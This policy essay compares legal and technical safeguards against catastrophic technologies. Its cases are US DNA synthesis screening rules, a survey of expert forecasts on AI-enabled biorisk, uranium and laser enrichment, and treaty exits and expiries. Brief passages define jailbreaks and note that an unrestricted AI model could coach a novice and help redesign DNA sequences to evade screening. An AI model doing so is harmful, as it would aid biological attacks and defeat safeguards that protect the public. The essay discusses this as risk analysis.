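Biology has few scarce materials to restrict, which is one reason so much attention goes to synthetic DNA. Researchers send a genetic sequence to a company, which makes the DNA and ships it to them. A company that screens orders first checks the customer and compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins. ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk* describes synthesis companies as one of the few points where a government can stop biological know-how from becoming a physical capability.

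The US government first issued screening guidance in 2010, as a voluntary "best practice", according to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (2026). An April 2024 framework then made screening a condition of funding. ASPR, the US health department's preparedness office, states on its page *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* that recipients of federal money for life sciences research could buy synthetic DNA only from providers that met the framework's requirements.

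President Trump rescinded the executive order behind this framework in January 2025, and in May he gave officials 90 days to revise or replace the framework. More than 400 days later, the Office of Senator Ossoff (2026) complained in a letter that it was unclear whether they had done so.

The gap was an accidental trial of the repeal test. The companies still had their screening software, and many kept using it under an industry protocol. But Gammack points out in *It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System* that screening costs money and delays some orders, so a company that skips it may win the customer. He is an executive at a DNA synthesis company and would benefit from a law that bound his rivals, but the incentive does not depend on his motives. Nobody seems to have measured how many suppliers cut back on screening during the gap.

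The White House issued the replacement policy on November 5, 2026. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its main requirements. Recipients of federal life sciences funding must buy synthetic DNA and RNA, and the benchtop machines that make them, only from certified suppliers. To be certified, a supplier must verify its customers, report flagged orders, keep records for at least eight years and screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the chemical letters of DNA and RNA. The federal National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) will test the screening software and maintain the list of dangerous sequences. Violators can lose their funding immediately and be ineligible for new funding for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The policy takes full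 effect in October 2027.

The rule for benchtop DNA synthesisers is a mandated barrier in the strict sense. It requires new machines to block any job that a verified screener has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline use. This partly addresses the cheapness test, because suppliers cannot screen DNA that laboratories print themselves.

The policy still leaves large gaps. It does not bind privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals, and a supplier that sells only to them has little reason to pay for screening. *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) relays further criticisms that biosecurity experts made to the journal Science. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins noted that the rules cover new benchtop machines but not the many already in use, and that researchers can alter DNA without synthesising it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford called the move from voluntary to verified screening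 real progress but doubted whether NIST would get enough money to do the work in time.

Congress could close the main gap. Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework* reports that a Senate bill Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026 would direct the Secretary of Commerce to require gene synthesis providers to screen orders and customers. The Nuclear Threat Initiative wants Congress to merge it with a similar House bill so that the duty to screen no longer depends on who funds the buyer. The Decoder's *AI can now coach amateur virologists* reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed an open letter supporting mandatory screening. Screening would cost their companies very little because the burden falls on DNA suppliers.

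The UK government published voluntary screening guidance in October 2024. The European Commission has included gene synthesis screening in a proposed biotechnology law, according to ARI (2026), an American advocacy group, but the law would not bind suppliers unless the European Parliament and the member states adopt it. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, suggests that American rules could spread screening abroad without a treaty, because foreign suppliers will want access to the American market. This is plausible only for companies that want American customers with federal grants. ChinaTalk puts China's share of the world's DNA synthesis providers at about 34 percent.

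### How much safeguards might lower the risk

No one has directly measured how many attacks screening would prevent. The best available substitute is a survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* (Williams, Righetti and colleagues, 2025). The survey asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the chance that people would cause an epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028. It then asked how their estimates would change if AI gained particular abilities and if governments and companies adopted particular safeguards.

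In the most relevant scenario, AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise a living influenza virus. One safeguard is that AI companies keep the weights of their most capable models private and protect those models against jailbreaks, which are attempts to trick a model into ignoring its restrictions. The other is that major economies require DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The last column of the table is based on the yearly risk staying the same for a decade.

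| Scenario | Median expert's yearly risk | Risk over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.3% | 3.0% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to synthesise influenza | 1.25% | 11.8% |
| The same, with the safeguards | 0.4% | 3.9% |

On these figures, the safeguards would remove about nine-tenths of the risk that AI had added. The estimate is for their combined effect, so it doesn't show what mandatory screening would achieve on its own. It also assumes that major economies generally require screening, which goes far beyond the American funding rule.

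These are opinions, and most of the same people were wrong on a related question. They did not expect AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. The median expert had put the yearly risk at 1.5 percent if that happened. The experts may still be right about the consequences of a capability even though they misjudged when it would arrive, but their error is a reason to treat all the figures with caution.

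Later evidence points the other way. Parry and colleagues found that most forecasters slightly lowered their estimates of the likelihood of an outbreak in 2028 after the laboratory trial in which chatbots failed to help novices complete the core tasks. Respondents also thought the likelihood of an outbreak would only double if a future trial found a fivefold benefit from chatbots. They evidently believe other obstacles, which may include intent, supplies and organisation, would still stop most of the people AI had helped in the laboratory.

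### Cheng's case for changing structure

Screening suppliers is an example of what Edward Cheng calls "structure", which he wants legislatures to use more often. A structural law changes the conditions under which people act, so that unwanted conduct becomes less profitable or more troublesome. Cheng calls a bare prohibition "fiat". His best example of structure is the American income tax, under which employers withhold tax from wages and banks report the interest they pay. He cites official studies showing that people comply far more fully on income covered by such arrangements than on other income, although evasion is illegal in both cases.

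Some structural laws mainly make offenders easier to catch, as surveillance cameras do, while others make the act itself difficult, as steel mailboxes do. The new American DNA policy combines both approaches. Its record-keeping and reporting duties help the authorities find suspicious customers, and benchtop machines that block a job stop them without help from the police.

Cheng thinks structure works well largely because it applies to institutions. Companies are fewer than individuals, have known addresses and have more to lose. They can also create risks that other people bear. For example, a shop profits from displays that encourage impulse buying, while the public pays the police to deal with the extra shoplifting that the displays cause. Similarly, a DNA company that skips screening keeps the revenue from a dangerous order and bears almost none of the harm. Requiring screening makes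 the company pay to stop such orders, which it is best placed to do.

According to Cheng, legislatures still tend to prefer fiat, partly because creating a new crime appears to cost nothing. Prosecutors handle it within their existing workload, whereas a structural law requires research and annoys those who must pay for it. NIST's situation fits this account, since its duties under the DNA policy depend on available funding.

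Engineered barriers can block harmless uses along with harmful ones. Many of the people who need DNA from a dangerous pathogen are working on vaccines or tests, and a screener that flags their orders delays useful research. Converted reactors likewise produce fewer neutrons for physicists who have no intention of building bombs. How serious this problem is depends on the barrier's design. A screening company can investigate a flagged order and then fill it, so an honest customer usually faces only a delay, but no review can restore the neutrons lost by changing a reactor's fuel. If false alarms become more common, researchers will also have a reason to look for suppliers with less strict screening.

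Barriers also remove discretion. A police officer can ignore a technical offence and a court can excuse an emergency, but a lock stops anyone without the key, however good their reason. That is why military commanders worried about codes that might not arrive. Cheng replies that discretion has drawbacks too, because when nearly everyone breaks a rule, officials choose whom to punish and may choose unfairly. He accepts that people lose something when they can no longer decide whether to obey, and that a state can impose structural controls without citizens noticing. He proposes to remedy hidden control with more openness and public participation in designing the rules.

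The freedom to disobey has very little value when the offence is making a pandemic virus, even if it has some when the offence is speeding, so this part of the case against structural barriers is much weaker for high-hazard technologies. The loss of officials' discretion matters more, because a barrier that nobody can override might block an urgent vaccine as well as an attack. An override that takes more than one person to use would be sensible, but any override is also a possible way in for an attacker.

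Cheng also worries that people who rely on a barrier may stop policing themselves. If a DNA machine rejects dangerous jobs, its users might assume that any job it accepts is safe. He says there is too little research to know how often this happens. If it does, adding a technical barrier would weaken the social norm that works alongside it.

### When two layers fail together

People often defend mixed safeguards by arguing that one layer will hold if the other fails. Suppose a disaster can happen only in a year when both a lock and a licensing law fail, and that the lock fails in 2 percent of years and the law in 5 percent. If the failures are independent, both fail in the same year with probability 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, or once in 1,000 years on average.

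Now suppose that in 1 percent of years something defeats both at once. It might be a civil war, or a corrupt official who issues the licences and also holds the codes. The chance that both layers fail becomes

0.01 + 0.99 × 0.001 ≈ 0.011,

or about 1.1 percent, which is eleven times higher. Over 30 years, the chance of at least one joint failure rises from about 3 percent to 28 percent. (If the original 2 and 5 percent already included the shared cause, the yearly figure would be about 1.04 percent, so the exact assumption hardly matters.)

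When both layers can fail from a shared cause, improving either layer reduces the joint risk very little. Halving the law's own failure rate, from 5 to 2.5 percent, lowers the joint risk only from 1.10 to 1.05 percent, whereas halving the probability of the shared cause lowers it to 0.6 percent. The problem may also go unnoticed for decades, because even with the shared cause there is a 72 percent chance of 30 years without a joint failure.

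Some of the safeguards described above could fail from a shared cause. NIST will maintain one list of dangerous sequences for every verified screener, so a gap in the list would let the same order through at every compliant supplier. A cheap, compact way of enriching uranium would weaken both reactor conversion and IAEA inspections. The safeguards in the forecasting survey could also fail together. Gammack warns that AI may help people redesign sequences so that current screening does not recognise them. An AI model without effective restrictions could therefore give a novice the advice that other models refuse and weaken the screening of what he orders.

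The calculation also assumes that an attacker has to get past both safeguards. If they guard alternative routes, the attacker needs only one to fail, and the same failure rates give a yearly risk of 1 − 0.98 × 0.95, or 6.9 percent. This applies to two DNA suppliers that both screen orders if a customer refused by one can try the other. Adding a third supplier with good screening would make the risk slightly higher, unless the suppliers told one another or the authorities which customers they had refused.

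## The argument that technical barriers wear away sooner

The main argument for expecting law to outlast technical barriers comes from Surden, who called structural constraints "significantly less durable regulators than legal constraints". In its simplest form, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A latent barrier is a cost in money, time or effort.
2. Technical progress lowers costs.
3. People do not notice the fall until the barrier gives way.
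4. A law can stay in force while costs fall.
5. Law is therefore the more durable safeguard.

Surden states the second and third premises more cautiously, as tendencies. He explains the third by saying that policymakers have little reason to ask what prevents unwanted conduct as long as something does. One of his examples is the radio tag, a tiny transmitter that identifies an object to a reading device several feet away. In 2007 nobody could easily tell what was in a stranger's closed briefcase, so society needed no rule against looking. If most goods carried tags that anyone could read through leather, the briefcase's owner would lose as much privacy without any legislative vote as if a legislature had repealed a law protecting it.

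Surden applied the argument to privacy and, more briefly, to copyright, and suggested it would fit other areas of law. He did not discuss weapons, where a barrier fails as soon as one dangerous group can cross it, perhaps many years before the act it had prevented becomes common.

The fourth premise also needs more support for weapons than for privacy. A law can become less effective while it remains in force, because more people can break it as costs fall. A privacy statute is worth having even if a few people violate it, but a ban on making a pandemic pathogen may fail completely with the first violation. The conclusion therefore follows only if the law remains effective as well as in force.

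### How long a barrier of cost lasts

Suppose a project costs C today, the cost halves every h years, and a group can spend B. After t years the cost is C × (1/2)^(t/h). The group can afford the project when the cost has fallen to B, which takes

T = log2(C/B) × h

years. Here log2(C/B) is the number of halvings needed. A project that costs $1 billion is 100 times too expensive for a group with $10 million, and it takes about 6.6 halvings to reduce a cost 100-fold. If the cost halves every two years, the group can afford the project in about 13 years.

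| Group's budget | Cost halves every 2 years | Every 5 years | Every 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 7 years | 17 years | 33 years |
| $10 million | 13 years | 33 years | 66 years |
| $1 million | 20 years | 50 years | 100 years |

The wait depends much more on how fast the cost falls than on how high it starts. If the project cost $10 billion instead of $1 billion, the group with $10 million would wait less than seven years longer. If the cost halved every four years instead of every two, the wait would double to about 27 years.

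The formula also helps explain why people might overlook the decline. After 12 years the cost has fallen by more than 98 percent, to about $16 million, but the group still cannot pay it. Anyone who judged the barrier by counting breaches would have found none at that point, although the barrier was little more than a year from failing.

In practice, groups have different budgets, so the number of capable actors rises gradually as the cost falls. Suppose, as an arbitrary illustration, that each halving of the cost doubles the number of groups that can afford the project. If the cost halves every two years, the law would have to halve each group's yearly chance of acting just as often to keep the overall yearly risk the same. After 13 years, that chance would have to be about 100 times lower.

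### What happened to uranium enrichment

Uranium enrichment is a good test of the second premise because it was the most expensive part of the Manhattan Project. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, Kemp (2014) argued that enrichment was no longer a technical barrier for most governments. Kemp, a former State Department adviser, studied the gas centrifuge, which spins at high speed to separate uranium isotopes by their slight difference in mass. He concluded that nearly all states could make a basic centrifuge without foreign help or any materials that export controls could keep from them.

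In MIT News' *3 Questions* interview, Kemp said the study covered the history of 21 centrifuge programmes. It included interviews with technical directors from nearly a dozen countries, among them Pakistan and Iran, and an analysis of what a centrifuge requires. He thought the technical barrier had slowly disappeared in the 1970s and 1980s. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), he found that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges "using only a minimum of technical and human resources".

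Milan (2025), in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons*, quotes Kemp on how far the scale of enrichment had shrunk. K-25, the wartime plant at Oak Ridge, consumed nearly three times as much electricity as Detroit. By the 1960s a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that would fit in a school cafeteria and produce enough uranium for one bomb a year. Kemp thought such a plant might cost as little as $20 million in 2014.

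K-25 cost about $500 million, or very roughly $6.5 billion in 2014 money. If the cost fell from that to $20 million over 69 years, it halved about every eight years on average. This exaggerates the decline, because K-25 was a much larger plant. The average is also misleading, because much of the fall came from a single change of method, from gaseous diffusion to centrifuges. The formula would have been a poor guide in 1950, because nobody could have predicted the date of that change from a trend.

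After the 1960s the barrier kept weakening for a different reason. Nextgov reports that Kemp wrote that the technology needed for nuclear weapons had stood still while states' capabilities had grown. Centrifuges once required the most advanced manufacturing tools available, but ordinary industry later surpassed those tools. In the formula, this is a rise in B rather than a fall in C. If the group's $10 million budget doubled every ten years, it could afford the $1 billion project in 11 years instead of 13. The second premise is therefore too narrow, because a barrier can wear away even if nobody improves the technology behind it.

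The third premise fits this history less well. Kemp's evidence includes secret studies by the American and British governments, which also supported the view that centrifuges were within reach. At least some officials therefore had evidence of the problem before the public did. But governments still relied heavily on controlling technology, and Kemp found that their existing policies would not have stopped the historical programmes.

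The histories alone cannot establish Kemp's claim about nearly all states, because countries that started centrifuge programmes were probably more capable, on average, than those that never tried. The claim therefore depends mainly on his analysis of the machine. A state can also have a centrifuge without having a working plant or a bomb, and Kemp says that Libya, and possibly Iraq, could not manage the research. In *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, a LobeLog commentary, Peter Jenkins praises the article but doubts that it will settle a question that has divided American nuclear specialists since 1945.

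If Kemp is right, export controls weakened along with the technical barrier, because they can restrict little once countries can make the goods at home. The NPT's ban on acquiring nuclear weapons does not depend on scarcity in the same way. The fourth premise is therefore more plausible for laws that forbid the dangerous act than for laws that only keep the goods it requires scarce.

### Laser enrichment

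Laser enrichment could lower the barrier again. It uses light tuned to affect uranium-235 more than uranium-238, so that other equipment can separate them. But its history is another reason not to assume that costs will fall steadily. Patrick White, a nuclear researcher, said in Louisville Public Media's *Land deal struck in Paducah for potential first-of-its-kind laser uranium enrichment facility* (2024) that the technology had been in development "in fits and spurts" for 50 years. The NRC licensed a commercial plant in North Carolina in 2012, but the company never built it, and the licence ended in 2021.

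The company, Global Laser Enrichment, then planned a plant at Paducah, Kentucky, to extract usable uranium from waste left by an old government enrichment plant. CSIS's *SILEX*, named after the company's process, reports that the company announced a successful large-scale demonstration in September 2025. It had already applied for a new licence. Staff at the regulator, the NRC, made a favourable preliminary recommendation in the *Environmental Impact Statement for the Global Laser Enrichment, LLC License Application* (2026) in March 2026 and confirmed it in October. The NRC issued the licence on November 30, 2026. World Nuclear News' *NRC issues licence for world's first commercial laser enrichment plant* (2026) says the review took 16 months, two months less than planned and half as long as earlier reviews of enrichment plants.

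The licence permits enrichment up to 8 percent uranium-235, which is suitable for reactor fuel but far below weapons grade. The company has not yet made a final decision to invest. WKMS's *Global Laser Enrichment granted license for first-of-its-kind uranium facility in Paducah* (2026) puts the cost of the plant at $1.76 billion and reports that the company hopes to start production by 2030. This figure is a poor guide to the cost of a small secret plant, because the Paducah plant is meant to supply power stations. The demonstration is evidence that the process works on a large scale, but not that it will be cheaper than centrifuges.

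Specialists also disagree about how much harder laser enrichment would be to detect. CSIS argues that a laser plant could look like an ordinary industrial building. Inspectors can recognise centrifuge plants by their size, power use and long rows of machines, but a laser plant could be smaller and use lasers and optical parts that many civilian industries buy. The company claims that its process uses less energy, though CSIS notes that outsiders have verified little of this. WKMS's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission staff recommend license for Global Laser Enrichment’s Paducah site* (2026) mentions studies that found laser methods need less space and power.

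The comparison with a large commercial plant probably overstates the change. A government hiding its enrichment would build a small plant, and Kemp thinks small centrifuge plants are already extremely hard to find. A hidden laser plant should therefore be compared with his cafeteria-sized centrifuge plant, and there seems to be no public evidence about how much harder the laser plant would be to find. CSIS also points out that the laser process still needs uranium hexafluoride, which centrifuges also use, so inspectors could continue to look for diverted material. CSIS considers the technology far beyond terrorist groups and worries mainly about states with advanced industries.

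The dispute is difficult to resolve because the important engineering details are classified, which slows copying but also prevents independent researchers from checking the claims. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies* called the risks "potentially significant but extremely hard to evaluate", and asked how commercial use in the United States would affect the technology's spread abroad. A profitable plant at Paducah would show other governments that the method was worth pursuing, even if they learned nothing about how it worked.

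CSIS wants governments to tighten export controls on the relevant equipment and develop inspection methods for laser plants before the technology spreads. Surden would recommend the same, but controls on widely used lasers and optics would burden many harmless buyers. The controls would also face the problem Kemp found with centrifuges if more countries learned to make the equipment themselves.

### Has the spread of technology made much difference?

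Montgomery accepts that nuclear technology spreads but argues that the net effect on the number of nuclear weapons states has been small. He cites a count of at least fourteen transfers of sensitive nuclear technology between 1958 and 2002, which had limited success. The Khan network is his main example of how acquiring equipment can fail to produce a working programme. He also thinks governments respond to each new danger in ways that partly cancel it, and his main evidence is that they tightened export controls after the discoveries in Iraq and the discovery of Khan's network.

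He borrows the political scientist Robert Jervis's term "quasi-homeostasis" for this pattern. On this view, a falling technical barrier prompts new controls, and the number of armed states stays about the same, roughly as a thermostat keeps a room's temperature fairly steady by turning on the heating when it gets cold.

Montgomery expects something similar from 3D printing, which some commentators thought would let almost anyone make parts for nuclear weapons. Printing centrifuge parts would still take skill, and governments already control some of the metal powders. Printed centrifuges would also give off as much heat as ordinary ones, and heat probably helped analysts find a secret North Korean enrichment site. Artificial intelligence might help a government design parts, but it might also help inspectors identify likely sites.

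This is a good objection to anyone who infers that cheap technology must lead quickly to more nuclear weapons, but a weaker one to Surden. Several of the reactions that keep Montgomery's system stable are legal, including regulation, export controls and arms control agreements. If governments have to add legal constraints to make up for weakened technical barriers, then those barriers wore away, as the argument predicts.

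The balance also depends on how quickly a technology becomes cheap. If that happened faster than officials could agree on new controls, they might not have the time that the slow progress of Khan's customers gave them. Montgomery's examples cannot show how rapid a change the system could handle, because they all come from a period when it coped reasonably well.

### Costs that do not fall

Some barriers depend on physical facts that progress cannot change. For instance, only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, and a bomb needs fissile material no matter how good its designer is. If part of a project's cost can never fall, the barrier may last much longer than the simple formula implies.

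Suppose $5 million of the project's $1 billion cost is fixed and the rest halves every two years. The group with $10 million would then wait about 15 years instead of 13. If the fixed part is $20 million, the group can never afford the project unless its budget grows. A small fixed cost may therefore matter more in the long run than a very large cost that is falling.

It is hard to know which costs are fixed. Engineers at the K-25 gaseous diffusion plant and at the later centrifuge plants faced the same physical task, because the proportion of uranium-235 in natural uranium was the same, but the cost of separating it fell enormously. While gaseous diffusion was the best large-scale method anyone had, people could easily have mistaken its price for a physical limit.

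A permanent physical requirement may do more to help inspectors than to keep a technology rare through cost alone. Even if enrichment became very cheap, a plant would still need uranium. Inspectors could count it, and governments could license the people who handle it.

### Watching for erosion

The third premise is the easiest to change, because governments can look for barriers that are weakening. Surden proposes that policymakers ask which barrier a new technology is lowering, what unwanted conduct that barrier now prevents, and what other safeguard could keep preventing it while allowing harmless uses. They could then add a law before the technology has spread, so that people would still face a constraint when the old barrier failed. He thinks such a law might also be easier to pass, because its supporters could present it as preserving an existing protection.

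The formula gives a rough estimate of how much warning this would provide. Suppose a government starts drafting rules when a project costs ten times what the most worrying group can afford. If the cost halves every two years, the government has about seven years before the group can afford the project. If it halves every six months, the government has only 20 months. Short warning is a particular concern for AI because the cost of training a model to a given level of performance has been falling fast.

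Warning is also useful only if officials act on it, and the NRC's commissioners deadlocked over forged licences despite years of warning. Watching prices wouldn't help much with a new method that makes the old one obsolete. Governments have had decades of notice about laser enrichment, but they might not get that long with the next technique.

Even a government that passes a law in time may end up with a weaker safeguard. Surden acknowledges that a law may prevent less than the physical obstacle it replaces, because people can violate it. For a high-hazard technology, the new law might last longer than the old barrier but be worse at stopping the most determined group. Monitoring makes the erosion of technical barriers less dangerous, but it doesn't make the barriers last longer.

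### Why so few capable states have nuclear weapons

Nine states have nuclear weapons, although many more could probably build them. Kemp's article lists more than a dozen countries that developed centrifuges independently, and many of them, such as Italy and Sweden, never built a weapon. Montgomery quotes the political scientist Jacques Hymans, who asked why so few states had nuclear weapons when the gap between capable and armed states kept growing.

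The gap is a problem for both sides. If the technical barrier disappeared by the end of the 1980s, supporters of the erosion argument have to explain what has restrained all these countries since. People who think technical barriers still provide most of the restraint have to explain why countries that had overcome the hardest one stopped there.

Kemp thinks politics and norms restrain most states that could build a nuclear weapon. He told MIT News that most of these states seem satisfied with knowing that they could build one if they ever needed it. Many have close economic and security ties with the United States and other opponents of proliferation, and building a bomb would put those ties at risk. Most governments have also promised under the NPT not to build one, and many regard keeping that promise as part of being a responsible country. He expects more trouble from isolated states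 such as North Korea, states that have made enemies of great powers, and states whose survival is at stake.

This explanation is convincing for Sweden and Italy, but Kemp seems too optimistic about how far norms can go. He cites chemical weapons as a precedent, saying that a very small number of dictators built them and that their regimes were shunned by other states and eventually collapsed. This leaves out the United States, which built a large chemical stockpile without being shunned or collapsing. Chemical weapons were also easier to give up because they were much less useful than nuclear ones.

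The organisational answer is that many governments cannot run a nuclear weapons programme well. Such a programme must combine many specialised tasks, and Montgomery notes that a programme designed around one way of producing fissile material may struggle to switch to another. Libya is the clearest example of a government that could not manage a weapons programme, though its motivation was also in doubt.

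These answers partly overlap. Kemp accepts that poor organisation will continue to stop a small number of states. Montgomery thinks a lack of motivation kept programmes in Japan, Switzerland, Sweden, Australia and West Germany at an early stage, and it seems unlikely that any of these countries was too badly organised to go further. Politics therefore probably explains most of the gap, while organisation explains why some of the governments that tried hardest made little progress.

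Kemp's answer only partly supports the erosion argument, because law was just one of the restraints that outlasted the technical barrier, along with alliances, trade and norms. The studies of the NPT suggest that the treaty contributed, but they don't show how much. If Kemp is right, governments should rely less on export controls and do more to reduce the reasons states want nuclear weapons, for instance by easing threats to their security. The treaty would still be useful as a public commitment, because a state that broke it would face consequences. But a capable state that lost its ally or faced a new enemy could change its mind and build a weapon fairly quickly, leaving less time for the law to work than when enrichment was hard.

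Export controls look more useful if the organisational account is right. A poorly run programme benefits from every component it can buy, so refusing to sell may delay it long enough for inspectors or diplomats to act. Montgomery warns that refusal may also signal that the equipment is valuable, whereas selling it might make the buyer dependent on foreign suppliers and easier to monitor. But no treaty or licence can keep another government badly organised. A new leader who put competent people in charge could remove this barrier in a few years, and the outside world would see no fall in prices as a warning.

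## The argument that legal constraints wear away sooner

The opposing argument starts from the fact that laws depend on politics. A legislature can repeal a ban in an afternoon, but it cannot pass a statute that makes uranium easy to enrich. The argument runs as follows:

1. A law restrains people only while those with the power to change or ignore it support it.
2. Rivalry between states and changes of government alter that support.
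3. Repeal or withdrawal can be quick.
4. Nobody can vote a physical difficulty away.
5. The technical barrier is therefore the more durable safeguard.

No author seems to defend the whole argument in one place, but several defend parts of it. Kühn's *Can We Still Regulate Emerging Technologies?* (2019) supports the first two premises. He wrote that governments that wanted arms control had usually set up technical working groups and updated the rules, but that several of them had since lost interest in restraint. He was answering the common claim that inventions such as hypersonic missiles were breaking up old arms control treaties. He did not conclude that technical barriers last longer, and he thought governments could still regulate new weapons.

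Other scholars take the first premise further. Schmidt's *Damaged Relations* cites the legal scholars Jack Goldsmith and Eric Posner among those who see international cooperation as a by-product of states' power and interests. If they are right, a treaty does little by itself to constrain states and should fail once those interests change. Proposals such as Ritchie's for "unmaking" nuclear weapons complexes rely on the fourth premise, because a state that has dismantled its plants cannot rearm just by deciding to.

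The fourth premise is weaker than it looks. A government cannot repeal the difficulty of enriching uranium, but it can pay to overcome it, as the United States did in the Manhattan Project. The leaders who would abandon a ban on a weapon are often the ones who would fund a programme to build it. For a rich and capable state, the technical barrier therefore mainly delays the weapon. The premise holds much better for terrorist groups and poor states, which cannot afford such a programme.

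### Leaving a treaty

A member of the NPT may withdraw on three months' notice if it judges for itself that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea gave notice in March 1993, after inspectors found discrepancies in its account of its plutonium, but suspended the withdrawal a day before it would have taken effect. In January 2003 it announced that it would leave the next day, arguing that it had served the rest of the notice period in 1993. The other members have never agreed on whether the withdrawal was valid.

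North Korea tested its first bomb in October 2006, more than three years after its one-day exit from the treaty. This fits the argument, but the treaty had stopped working before the exit. North Korea already had a reactor and spent fuel containing plutonium, and it had expelled the inspectors in December 2002. The treaty had helped earlier, when the inspectors' discovery led to a 1994 agreement with the United States under which North Korea froze its plutonium production for eight years.

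The convention banning anti-personnel landmines is a cleaner test, because landmines are cheap and simple, so there is almost no technical barrier to making them. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left the convention in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five border Russia or its ally Belarus, and Russia, which never joined, had used mines heavily in Ukraine. Each government gave the required six months' notice. Finland had finished destroying its stockpile of about a million mines in 2015, so it had to make or buy new ones, a small obstacle for an industrial country.

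The convention's drafters foresaw that a country might want to leave during a war. If a member is fighting when its notice period ends, its withdrawal takes effect only when the war ends. Ukraine instead announced in 2025 that it was suspending its obligations, although the convention has no procedure for suspension. The clause prevented Ukraine from withdrawing when it most wanted to, but no one was in a position to enforce it.

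States that leave a treaty lose some cooperation from other countries, which counts against the view that treaties only reflect interests. Schmidt compared how often other countries ratified agreements with a departing state before and after it left. The treaty's remaining members ratified 7.9 percent fewer agreements with the departing state over the next seven years, while non-members showed no similar reaction. The effect was larger for more prominent exits, and leaving a security or economic treaty also reduced cooperation on other subjects. A loss of this size might make a government hesitate to leave a fisheries agreement, but it probably would not deter a government that fears invasion.

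### A treaty that ran out

Some laws expire without anyone repealing them. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each side up to 1,550 deployed warheads, 700 deployed missiles and bombers, and 18 inspections a year of the other's facilities, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). The two governments extended it for five years in 2021, the only extension its text permitted, and it expired on February 5, 2026.

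Russia had proposed that both sides keep to the main limits for a time. Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reports that Washington showed no interest, saying it wanted a better agreement that included China. China has resisted and wants the United States and Russia to make large cuts first. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads and the other two at more than 5,000 each. The three presidents met in Shenzhen on November 19 and agreed that a nuclear war must never be fought. Their statement contained no reductions, and Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* reports that they set no timeline for talks.

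This strongly supports the second premise, since no change in missiles or warheads had made the limits unworkable. The treaty had also weakened long before it ended. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, so each side relied mostly on its own intelligence to check the other.

But New START itself replaced START I, which was signed in 1991 and expired in 2009. A treaty with much weaker verification covered the gap until New START came into force in 2011. Legal limits on the two arsenals lasted about twice as long as either of the main treaties because governments kept renewing them. If the two countries agree on a successor in the next few years, the 2026 expiry may look like the start of another gap. No latent barrier limits the arsenals in the meantime, since both countries already have the weapons and could put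 stored warheads on existing missiles.

### Iran, still a member

Iran's obligations under the NPT remain in force, but inspectors can no longer check its main nuclear sites. The United States and Israel bombed Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan in June 2025, and the sites came under attack again in the war that began on February 28, 2026. La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports that inspectors have had no access to the main sites for more than 16 months. On November 15, Deputy Foreign Minister Kazem Gharibabadi said inspectors would get no access until the war had definitively ended and Iran's conditions had been met.

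The IAEA therefore does not know what has happened to 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent, which it estimates would be enough for up to ten weapons if enriched further. The agency has visited Iran once since June 2025, to see the Bushehr power station, according to JNS's *Iran says IAEA can’t resume inspections until US military threat removed*. It has never inspected one of Iran's enrichment plants, at Isfahan, and does not know exactly where the plant is. Its director, Rafael Grossi, told the UN Security Council in October that the agency had seen no attempt to repair the damaged facilities.

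Iran's government says it is meeting its obligations. The IAEA's board disagreed in September and voted to refer Iran to the Security Council, according to 刁 and 沙达提's *伊朗专家会议呼吁审议退出《不扩散核武器条约》* (2026). They also report that on November 12 the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints Iran's supreme leader, urged the authorities to consider leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). TASS's *Iran’s Parliament ready to expedite legislation on NPT withdrawal* reported on November 23 that members of parliament had registered withdrawal bills, and that a senior lawmaker said parliament could pass one quickly once the state decided to withdraw.

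Iran had not yet decided to leave the treaty. Khatiri (2026), in *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty*, quotes an Iranian legislator who warned that leaving would look like a move towards nuclear weapons and would help other countries act against Iran. These risks are how the treaty restrains a member that regrets joining. So far they have kept Iran in, even after two rounds of bombing.

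The case supports the first premise but suggests that repeal is the wrong event to watch, because inspections weakened while the treaty's text stayed the same. The bombing also brought the two kinds of safeguard into conflict. Damage to the plants made enrichment physically harder, but Naharnet's *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* reports that Iran cited the threat of further attacks as its reason for not discussing inspections, and supporters of withdrawal cite it too. Whether the trade-off was worthwhile depends largely on what happened to the missing uranium, which inspectors would ordinarily have been able to determine.

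### How often treaties and constitutions end

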